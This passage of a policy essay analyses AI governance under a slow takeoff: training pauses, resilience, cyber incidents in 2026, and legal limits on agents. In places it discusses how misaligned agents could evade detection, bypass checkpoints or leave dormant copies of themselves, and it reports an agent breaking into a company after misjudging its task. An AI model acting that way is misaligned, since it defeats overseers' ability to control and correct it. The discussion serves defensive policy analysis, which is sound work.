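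A training pause sets dF/dt to zero, which leaves only h(F). Suppose the systems in use pose a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each month and the pause lasts 60 months, as Plan A's does. If nobody learns anything about safety, the chance of catastrophe during the pause is 1 − e^(−0.005 × 60), or 26 percent. If safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, Gan's figure, the monthly risk falls throughout the pause and the total is about 5.6 percent. Half of that risk comes in the first eight months.

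In this model, a training pause is therefore not worthwhile without safety research, and its benefit depends heavily on the speed of learning. Gan chose the figure of 0.086, rather than measuring it, so that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a reduction the AI Futures Project had judged strict safety rules could achieve. The equation also assumes that new knowledge makes existing systems safer. Better monitoring would do so, but some discoveries might help only in training new models.

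A more serious omission for slow diffusion is that h in Gan's equation depends on how capable the systems are but not on how much people have entrusted to them. If agents took on more responsibility throughout the pause, h would rise even though F stayed the same. The last row below assumes that this doubles the underlying danger every year.

| During a 60-month training pause that starts at 0.5 percent a month | Chance of catastrophe |
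|---|---|
| No growth in safety knowledge | 26 percent |
| Knowledge grows by 0.043 a month | 10 percent |
| Knowledge grows by 0.086 a month | 5.6 percent |
| Knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, but spreading use doubles the underlying danger every year | 13 percent |

With these numbers, the spread of AI use more than doubles the remaining risk. Stopping that spread would help about as much as a large improvement in safety research.

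### How long rivals could keep to it

Gan also models whether two rival countries would keep an agreement to pause training. One is six months ahead. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months. If the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it starts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it has more chips. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond to cheating, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

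Inspections have to become more intensive to make up for the lost time, until they cost more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can hold for 31.8 months, which is as far as the example goes, because too little of the planned 36-month pause then remains for cheating to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot reach an agreement at all. If both countries also promise to do equally good safety research, and inspectors verify it, the agreement can hold for 25.5 months instead of 18.9. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement to start at the original monitoring cost.

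Even while the agreement holds, inspections provide limited reassurance. At the start, the lowest sufficient level of monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is just enough to deter cheating because Gan values the agreement at 2.5 for each country, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. A government that valued victory more highly would cheat at this level of monitoring.

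Gan says no evidence guides the choice of these values, and the results are sensitive to them. The main example uses milder risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario. With the scenario's risks, the agreement can hold only between month 6.1 and month 10.4, because before month 6.1 neither side believes the other would dare to restart the race. The low chances of catastrophe below also assume that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from the other country. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe instead of about 7 percent.

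The main results assume a takeoff of 18 months at full speed. In an appendix Gan repeats them for 36 months.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| How long the agreement can hold | 18.9 months | 19.1 months |
| Chance of catastrophe if both countries race | 80 percent | 87 percent |
| If both pause training for 24 months | 6.7 percent | 26.1 percent |
| If both pause training for 36 months | 2.3 percent | 10.3 percent |
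| Best time for the leader to start a pause alone | At once | Month 14.8 |
| Chance of catastrophe after that lone pause | 29 percent | 49 percent |

Doubling the length of takeoff hardly affects how long the agreement lasts, since that depends mostly on the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring. But the same pause removes less of the danger when takeoff is longer. Most of the danger that remains in the 36-month case comes from the follower, whose safety research Gan assumes is slower than the leader's. If the two were equally fast, the 10.3 percent would fall to 1.5 percent.

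Even 36 months is short for a slow takeoff. Gan calls it slow because the AI Futures Project's forecasters mostly expect 9 to 18 months, although they give a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 3.6 years in one forecast and 15.5 years in another. A 19-month agreement would outlast an 18-month takeoff, but it would cover about half of a three-year takeoff and a sixth of a ten-year one. Governments facing a slow takeoff would therefore need a renewable agreement, and Gan's model doesn't cover renewal.

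Carlsmith's preferred arrangement comes closer to that. He would like rules that apply at every new level of capability, with a standard that developers must meet before they go further. He thinks it misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers solve alignment and after which everything returns to normal. He also doubts Gan's starting point, that each country would gain by cheating on a rival that kept its word. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes ahead, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. If the rival is rushing, you may want to get there first. But if it is holding back, rushing raises your own risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and victory may not be worth that. Countries that saw things this way would need much less policing. In a slow takeoff, they might not see things this way, because one more year of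 progress would seem to add very little danger.

### Carlsmith and Bostrom on the cost of delay

Carlsmith argues for restraint because making AI safe takes time, and in some realistic scenarios developers will not have enough unless they slow down. In his view, anyone who accepts this but rejects all restraint is planning to die in those scenarios. He argues that governments should at least make sure they can slow development if the evidence gets worse. He expects a pause of a few years to be feasible and the first years to be the most valuable. He is much less hopeful about a pause lasting decades, because governments can count data centres more easily than they can detect research on better methods.

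In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure, so delaying it also puts them at risk. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If success would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If waiting makes the launch safer, some delay is worthwhile, but usually only months or a few years.

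Their disagreement depends partly on the annual death rate. Bostrom derives a rate of 2.5 percent from those 40 remaining years. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75 percent, the share of people who actually die each year, which roughly matches Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe at launch is 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value every year. For someone who wants only to live to see safe superintelligence, the best delay is then about five months at Bostrom's rate and about ten years at Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's rate is better for delays of a few years, although it would rise over a longer wait as the people now alive grew older. He also gives great weight to future generations, whom Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves out. For them, the relevant risk of delay is that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime, which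 Carlsmith puts at about 0.1 percent a year.

Bostrom favours a different kind of pause from MIRI's. He would reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then wait, typically for months or a few years, before using it widely. He argues that researchers would make rapid progress once they could study the real system, and would then run into diminishing returns. This plan suits a world in which a dangerous system appears on a particular day, and Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no such day. In a slow takeoff the real system would arrive gradually, so researchers would gain their insights over many years and could not gain them all during one short pause.

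He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The world might become more dangerous just as powerful AI comes within reach, because weaker systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons, put large numbers of autonomous drones in the air or disrupt politics, or because the rising stakes could provoke a war. A long pause at that point would prolong the danger.

Carlsmith accepts that risk and describes others. He worries most that enforcing a pause would concentrate power, particularly if countries merged their AI projects into one or let a single military impose the rules. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states, either because only they held back or because inspectors learned their methods. An international body would have to examine detailed evidence that a company's next step was safe before the company took it, and some of the inspectors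 might work for a rival government. Knowledge and chips could accumulate during the pause, leaving society to absorb years of progress at once when it ended. A badly handled pause could also turn people against restraint without making anyone safer.

Several of these problems are worse for long pauses than for short ones, and worse between countries than within one. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about domestic rules. An aviation regulator can stop an unsafe aircraft without building aircraft itself, and an AI regulator could do the same with models. He still supports serious efforts at an international agreement, since even temporary success could provide the most useful years of delay.

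### Does a slow takeoff favour pausing later?

If governments can sustain a training pause for only a few years, they should probably start it later in a slow takeoff, when it would help most. In Gan's 36-month case, a leader acting alone does best to start in month 14.8, but in the 18-month case it should start at once. Later systems are also more useful for alignment research, both as objects of study and as researchers. By then people will have seen more failures and may be more willing to accept restrictions.

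MIRI argues against waiting because nobody can predict when a system will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it. Meanwhile, chips will spread to more places, some of them secret. *The Closing Window*, a paper MIRI published in June 2026, analyses how such developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Waiting also relies on takeoff being slow. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, which would be before Plan A's own deal.

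The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because preparing for a training pause is different from starting one. Alexander expects the equipment for verifying an agreement to take one or two years to develop, and Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at under $10 billion. Governments could pay for that and begin tracking chips now, at little cost if the pause never came. (When they should use these powers is a separate problem.)

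Developers can stop a training run tomorrow or in five years without their customers noticing, but a pause on use gets harder every year, as firms lose the staff who used to do the work they now delegate to AI. A bank that still employs loan officers can decline to give their job to an agent. Years after dismissing them, it would have to stop lending while it hired and trained replacements.

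## How far would resilience go?

A training pause would leave firms and public offices relying on the agents they already have, and some of those agents would fail. Resilience is meant to make such failures survivable. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to prevention because they doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's dangers before people start using it. A hospital can buy a generator without predicting when or why the power will fail, but it has to buy it before the outage. Much of their policy consists of similar preparations.

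### Four kinds of measure

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sort resilience measures into four kinds.

| Measure | Examples | Useful whatever AI becomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, technical experts in government, openness about high-stakes systems | Yes |
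| Defending against particular dangers | Early-warning systems, duties to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Open models, competition between developers, several regulators instead of one | No: it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

If agents may have the wrong goals, distributing AI widely has both a benefit and a risk. Firms that use unrelated models from several developers are less likely to suffer correlated failures. But nobody can recall an open model, whose files anyone may download and run. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in one three years after its release, copies would still be in use around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course, but governments can do so only for open models that developers have not yet released.

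Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is cybersecurity. When worms began spreading through computer networks and causing billions of dollars of damage, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested code automatically, released fixes more reliably and paid outsiders to report flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat AI-written phishing emails the same way. A model cannot distinguish a persuasive email meant for a marketing campaign from one meant for a theft, so they would rely on mail filters, browser warnings and staff training instead of trying to build a model that refuses to write phishing emails.

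They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Somebody who gets instructions from an AI system still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to get past these checks. These measures work equally well whether the instructions come from an AI system or a textbook.

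### The case against nonproliferation

In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published another essay by the pair, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but he thought its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons have one, enriched uranium, which is very hard to do without, and controlling it still took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They think AI has no physical equivalent. The main techniques are common knowledge, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Controls on chips, which advocates of a halt would call the equivalent, mostly limit who can train a model, and far more people can run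 a model that someone else has trained.

To keep dangerous capabilities out of most hands, a government would therefore have to restrict open models, license new releases, and tighten these controls as AI improved. If someone then discovered a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail all at once, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out extraordinary measures, but they want a stronger justification for them. They give three marks of such a measure:

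- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the reasons for it must be. By this standard, they consider US export controls on chips a modest intervention. They also have little objection to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

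This standard applies differently to goal-directed AI. The developer is one step removed from the harm when a criminal misuses a model, but is among the people most directly responsible when an agent breaks into a company because it misjudged its task, as Claude did in 2026. The harm in that case was also real, though small. A rule on how developers test and release agents would therefore look less extraordinary than Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of misuse suggests, if a legislature passed it in the ordinary way.

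Their argument about open models is harder to answer. If restrictions gain only a few months, those months help only if somebody uses them to make repairs. But they acknowledge that resilience has a weakness too. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American federal government is bad at all of this. Issuing an executive order aimed at a handful of companies is much easier. They hope governments will get better at ordinary policymaking, but a country whose government doesn't could end up with neither good defences nor effective restrictions.

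### When the attacker is an agent

The 2026 essay concedes that the slow adoption on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their economic forecast does nothing to delay attackers. A criminal can use a new open model on the day it appears, while the hospital he attacks may still be trying to fund last year's software. Slow diffusion can therefore make matters worse for a time, because victims adopt AI more slowly than attackers.

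They have human attackers in mind here. An AI agent that attacks from outside needs even less preparation than a criminal does, because nobody has to decide to attack. But the defences are much the same. A leaked password does the same damage whoever finds it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect measures against misuse to protect people from misaligned AI too. The summer's incidents support this expectation. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

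Resilience measures offer less protection against an agent that already works for the organisation and has been given a password. A mail filter offers little protection if the agent's job is to read the mail, and screening DNA orders will not stop a dangerous order if the agent does the screening. Slow adoption does protect against this kind of agent, but only until its good record leads the organisation to give it more access.

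Much of society's experience of resilience comes from hazards such as floods, which don't plan around defences. Burglars and hackers do, but their natural abilities have changed little from one generation to the next, so lessons learned from one gang were usually still useful against another. If AI agents improve every year, a defence that worked against last year's agents may give false confidence.

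Narayanan and Kapoor offer fuzzers as a counterexample. These programs bombard software with unusual inputs until it crashes, and for years they have found flaws on a scale that no person could match. They are free to anyone and have helped defenders more than attackers, so society has already lived through one jump to superhuman ability in this field. But a fuzzer only finds a flaw. A person then decides whether to repair it, sell it or use it, and a limited number of people have the skill and inclination to attack. An AI agent can find a flaw and exploit it without anyone making that decision. The history of fuzzers is therefore good evidence that defenders can cope with the discovery of more flaws, but weaker evidence that they can cope with systems that also exploit them.

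### Control without alignment

The AI Futures Project accepts that defences of this kind belong in any safety plan while AI is near human ability, because they give people time to find something better. It concedes that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and had little agency, but it expects them to become inadequate as AI advances.

To explain why, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all adversaries into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will probably stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. The point is that everyday security relies on assumptions that a spy agency can't make. A company can be sure that its spam filter isn't plotting against it, that its enemies will spend only a limited amount on attacking it, and that the law will continue to protect it. An intelligence service knows that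 its own staff may be working for the enemy, so it works hard to check their loyalty. The AI Futures Project sees alignment as the equivalent of that loyalty and argues that no amount of ordinary security can replace it.

The analogy is about superintelligence, but in a slow takeoff the assumptions would probably fail at different times. The law might protect companies for decades, but they would have reason to doubt their own tools much sooner, once a possibly misaligned agent was running the spam filter. Firms would therefore need evidence about the goals of their security agents long before any agent resembled Mossad. Still, intelligence services do survive traitors, in part because they limit what each officer can see. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give every system only the access its task requires, which would limit what a disloyal agent could do, though it wouldn't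 make the agent loyal.

The usual reply to the AI Futures Project is that defenders have AI too. They can search their own systems first, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that they can examine the inside of a suspect model. There is good evidence for the first advantage. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions at which officials used advanced models to search the government's public code for weaknesses before anyone could exploit them.

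Finding flaws is only part of a defender's work, though. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. An attacker's program can detect whether it has broken in, and automated systems work well with such clear results. Defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but defenders act on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the service it was meant to protect. Somebody therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Chismon concludes, as Martin reports, that organisations cannot yet rely on autonomous defence.

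Those problems would arise even with perfectly loyal agents. Autonomous defence also requires giving agents wide access to live systems, which is a drawback if they might be misaligned. Britain is building Cyber Shield, in which AI agents are to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. It may well prevent more harm than it causes, but it is in some tension with the two camps' joint position that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. Like any such defence, it would also need agents that know more than the attackers they face.

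### What held in autumn 2026

The PHP emergency of October 2026 was a large, unplanned test of resilience. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, and researchers had used AI to find two flaws in it that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai 2026) collected the first reactions, including reports that the details had leaked before a fix was ready. The PHP team released the fix at 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

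CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives the clearest account of the timing, though the company sells the kind of protection it describes. Its temporary filter was running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix, and it blocked 17 internet addresses before the flaws were formally published. Over five days, CrowdSec saw 1,187 addresses try to exploit the flaws, and the number of new ones levelled off at about 130 a day. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Attacks eventually succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of a wider wave by late October.

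Other defences failed. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) points out that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The official release covered only the four newest series. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update. Some websites went into maintenance mode as a precaution, and Japanese banks went offline.

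Luck also played a large part. Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected, and most of the attack code in circulation worked only under ideal laboratory conditions, as experts told Greig (2026) in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. If a reliable method had existed on 17 October, attackers would have had four days to use it before the fix arrived. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of a disaster can't settle that question, because nobody knows how much was due to the response and how much to the flaws being hard to exploit.

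A month later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software written for security testing together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One of the security-testing programs, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The agency had seen no new kinds of weakness. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, so they could find in minutes a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Normal good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although much of the advice is years old and many organisations have never followed it.

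The report also undercuts part of their case. The open models that make nonproliferation impractical were helping to drive the attacks.

The NCSC's tone changed a week later, after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. Many of the operators who had spent a day in October finding out whether they ran PHP would struggle to follow that advice.

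Most of these attacks were also easy to detect. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. An influence-seeking agent would have good reason to avoid detection, and would probably already have a legitimate account. The closest thing to a test of this is an incident at the AI Security Institute involving its own agents. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, a briefing for British accountants, the institute's report credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. *Cyber roundup* adds that people's vigilance matters more than technical barriers as agents become more capable. But people tend to become less vigilant when an agent has been right for a year.

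### Surviving the off switch

Official advice increasingly assumes that some attacks will succeed. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and to plan how to respond and recover their data. For AI agents, recovery may involve switching off systems that people rely on.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026), Gruetzemacher starts from that problem. He considers cases in which AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For the costly cases, he recommends plans for cutting off what the systems need, such as data centres, networks and electricity. For the impossible ones, he recommends acting early so that regaining control becomes possible, though still costly. His examples include fitting power facilities with physical shutdown controls that only people can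 operate, and using hardware that stops an autonomous system from acting without cryptographic permission.

If an AI system is working against people, Gruetzemacher would have them escalate step by step. They might begin by isolating a few machines and, in the worst case, shut down the power supply. That could kill many people by itself. He therefore wants societies to prepare for their own countermeasures, above all by securing food, medicines and backup power. Such preparations would save lives, and leaders would also be more willing to order a shutdown that they expected their country to survive. (Who should have the legal power to order one is a separate matter.)

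He also expects resilience to make an AI system planning to take control less certain of success. This bears on Christiano's story, in which influence-seeking systems behave well for as long as people could recover from losing them. Food stocks and trained staff would extend that period, but also the time in which a misaligned system looked trustworthy.

Recovery might be slow. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and restart when the network came back. People would have to keep parts of the network off until they had dealt with the copies, so a fallback that lasts one night would not be enough.

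His plan fits slow dependence less well. He classes such dependence as accidental loss of control, along with agents that interact too fast for people to follow, and for accidents he recommends circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These work well on runaway trading because stopping the trading ends the danger, but switching off agents would put a society in danger if it had forgotten how to manage without them.

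Companies that supply agents affect how hard that would be. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) proposes indicators for judging these companies, adapted from a framework for countries. As a company's agents spread, particularly into critical infrastructure, customers come to depend on them, which makes society more vulnerable. The company can help people cope by providing monitoring tools and support during failures, and help them adapt by limiting risky uses, testing thoroughly and reporting openly on what went wrong. As a trial, the researchers applied the indicators to Microsoft's public documents.

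Simons and colleagues warn that "resilience" can become an empty buzzword that companies use to argue against regulation while leaving everyone else to adjust. Their trial is open to a related criticism, since a company can publish excellent guidance that its customers ignore. A better measure would be how long those customers could keep working if the agents were switched off, which can hardly be learned from a supplier's documents.

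### Fallbacks and dependence

Slow diffusion gives people time to build fallbacks. An organisation can introduce agents one task at a time, see what breaks during small outages and keep the old procedure until it trusts the new one. But dependence on the agents grows during the same years, and it can easily grow faster than the fallbacks.

Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers who each handle 10 cases a day. Of these 1,000 daily cases, 400 are urgent. Every year agents take over another tenth of the original work and the office lays off ten people. If the agents stop, the remaining staff put aside their other work and process cases by hand. The last column assumes that staff who never practise processing cases by hand become 10 percent slower at it each year.

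| Years since the office began using agents | Staff left | Cases a day by hand, with regular practice | Cases a day by hand, without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 800 | 648 |
| 4 | 60 | 600 | 394 |
| 6 | 40 | 400 | 213 |
| 8 | 20 | 200 | 86 |

If staff don't practice working without the agents, by the fourth year the office can no longer cover its urgent cases without them. Regular practice takes a few days' work a year and delays this until after the sixth year. Ordinary working days don't change when the office loses this ability, so nobody will notice unless they switch off the agents and try to cover the cases themselves.

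After the sixth year, practice isn't enough. The office could pay former staff to remain on call, or prepare a much simpler emergency procedure, such as repeating last month's payments. It could also buy agents from a second supplier, which would help if a fault disabled the first supplier's model, but not if the government had to shut down all agents.

Slow diffusion is worse than fast in one respect, because it leaves fewer people who could take the work back. If an office replaced all its caseworkers with agents within a year, most of them would still remember the job and many would be looking for work, so the office could rehire them. Over fifteen years, they would retire or move on, and few new people would learn the job. An office that adopts agents slowly therefore needs to prepare more, including by training people for work they may never have to do, although it also has more time.

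Most organisations will probably do too little of this on their own. A firm that keeps spare staff and rehearses shutdowns has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and other firms that rely on it. Governments could require such rehearsals where a long outage would endanger lives, much as hospitals have to test their generators.

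## What should AI agents be barred from doing, and who could stop them?

The benefits office would need fewer fallbacks if it had never let agents take over its urgent decisions. Limiting agents' authority is a third kind of policy, alongside halting development and preparing for harm. Developers can keep improving agents and firms can keep using them, but the law reserves some powers for people and ensures that somebody can revoke any powers given to agents. Such limits suit a slow spread because organisations hand over authority in steps, and a rule can apply at each step.

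| Limit | What it requires | Who would enforce it | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authorisation | A person approves every decision of a certain kind | The industry's regulator, and courts when somebody contests a decision | Approve everything unread, or split one large decision into many small ones |
| Ban on running critical systems | No agent operates a power grid or payment system on its own authority | The bodies that license operators | Call the agent an adviser |
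| Identification | Every agent carries a credential that leads to a responsible person or company | Online platforms, banks and payment networks | Run the agent on a private computer without a credential |
| Liability and insurance | Whoever supplies or uses an agent pays for the harm it does, and can prove they are able to | Courts and insurers | Put the agent in a company with no money |
| Limits on assets | Agents own nothing and spend only up to a cap | Banks and company registries | Use a human front man or cryptocurrency |

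### Decisions that need a person

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) mentions in a footnote an unusually strict Texas rule of the first kind. Firms that review whether medical treatment is necessary may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly". Software can still approve treatment at once, so the rule preserves much of the time saved and requires a person only where a mistake would deny care. The word "partly" should prevent firms from having a clerk sign the software's refusals. But if a doctor reads an AI summary and then refuses treatment, an inspector will struggle to tell whether the doctor or the software decided. Under a weaker Colorado rule, people harmed by certain automated decisions can request a human review from January 2027, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

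Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee a real check. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that people could not do the checking those policies relied on. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3 percent of the time. If trained pilots with their own lives at stake seldom stop when the rules require it, an office worker on the two-hundredth approval of the day probably won't either.

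*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the practical power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. An overseer who sees only the final result of an agent's forty steps lacks the information, even if they have the authority.

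Proper checks take a lot of staff time, so the law has to limit them to a few decisions. Suppose a bank's agents make 10,000 payments a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or about 67 full-time staff. Checking the largest 1 percent would take five hours. An agent could then avoid the check by splitting a large payment into small ones, as money launderers do with deposits, so the rule would have to apply to totals over a week or a month.

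A less burdensome measure is a compulsory wait. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay before certain transfers become final, or require that deleted files stay recoverable for a time. A person could then intervene without approving every action.

### What a delay does to a very capable agent

Waiting periods may slow the most capable agents most. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents searching for improvements among many ideas, most of them useless. Testing an idea takes the same time for every agent, and some ideas can be tested only after others have succeeded. Intelligence affects only the choice of what to test next. The "superintelligent" agent picks the best available idea 90 percent of the time, the "regular" agent does so 10 percent of the time, and both otherwise choose at random.

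Luuk then put checkpoints at ten ideas that many others depended on. In the digital version, an ordinary test takes 1 unit of time and a checkpoint takes 20. In the physical version, where agents have to run real experiments, an ordinary test takes 100 units and a checkpoint takes 500. The table gives the average time to finish over 100 runs.

| Agent | Without checkpoints | With checkpoints | Slowdown |
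|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent, digital | 10.5 | 51.5 | 4.9 times |
| Regular, digital | 90.3 | 146 | 1.6 times |
| Superintelligent, physical | 979 | 1,846 | 1.9 times |
| Regular, physical | 8,753 | 10,093 | 1.2 times |

The superintelligent agent wastes very little time on bad ideas, so waiting takes up most of its schedule. Checkpoints therefore slow it proportionally more than the regular agent, but in the digital version the regular agent loses more time, about 56 units compared with 41. The delays cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, and it still finishes sooner with checkpoints than the regular agent does without them.

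These results assume that agents can't skip checkpoints, don't race one another, and always get through if they wait. Checkpoints would be more useful than the simulation suggests if reviewers sometimes refused agents, particularly in a slow takeoff, where agents are closer to the regular agent and delay alone changes little.

Checkpoints that capable agents can avoid are worse than none. Luuk did not simulate this case, but his figures allow a rough estimate. A superintelligent agent that avoided all ten checkpoints would finish in 10.5 units of time, while regular agents that obeyed them would take 146. Its speed advantage would grow to about 14 times. Firms that skipped the checkpoints could also gain an advantage over honest firms that waited.

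Luuk accepts that such controls fail against an agent that bypasses them and acts before anyone can respond. He considers this most likely in purely digital settings, such as financial transfers at machine speed, so he recommends physical keys and approval by more than one person. He concedes that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could quickly exploit, control would be futile and only alignment would be left. He doubts that superintelligence alone would make control futile, because the agent would also need the access to exploit the flaw and enough time before people reacted.

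The simulations support Luuk's broader claim, that governments should limit control before intelligence, less than they may appear to. The claim rests on a formula for an agent's impact, IKC + KC + C, in which I is intelligence, K knowledge and C control, each between 0 and 1. The formula can also be written C(1 + K + IK), so halving an agent's control always halves its impact, whereas raising its intelligence from zero to the maximum, with full knowledge, only raises its impact from 2C to 3C. The priority of control is an assumption built into the formula, which Luuk himself calls an accounting device. The assumption is sensible where the controls are very powerful, since even a mediocre agent in charge of a dam can flood a town.

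### Critical systems

A ban on agents running critical systems has support from both of the usual camps, at least for current AI. It is also fairly easy to enforce, because few organisations run power grids or payment systems and most of them need a licence. It is harder to decide what counts as running one. Engineers may follow an AI "adviser" so closely that it effectively runs the system. An agent may also control something that the ban doesn't cover but that a covered system depends on. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. A ban that covered only water plants would not have prevented this.

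Regulators would do better to judge an agent by the effects it could have. They could check whether an instruction from the agent could interrupt an essential service before a person had time to cancel it, and repeat the check whenever the operator gave the agent new permissions. Regulators would then be less likely to miss thousands of small transfers of responsibility from people to agents.

The ban has drawbacks too. Agents might balance a grid more efficiently than people, and can repair a software flaw before the on-call engineer responds. A strict ban would rule out the most ambitious forms of automated cyber-defence, and Britain's Cyber Shield might become one of these. One compromise would allow an agent to take reversible protective steps, such as isolating a machine, but require a human decision for anything that cuts off customers.

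Operators whose agents have run for years without trouble will ask regulators to lift the limits. A good record is weak evidence of an agent's goals, so a regulator could first require an outside examination of the model and an unannounced drill in which staff shut the agent down and keep the service running themselves.

### Agents that nobody answers for

A regulator can't enforce any of these limits without knowing whose agent it is dealing with. Payment companies have begun linking agents to their users. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's government, explains why this kind of identification is hard to extend to every agent.

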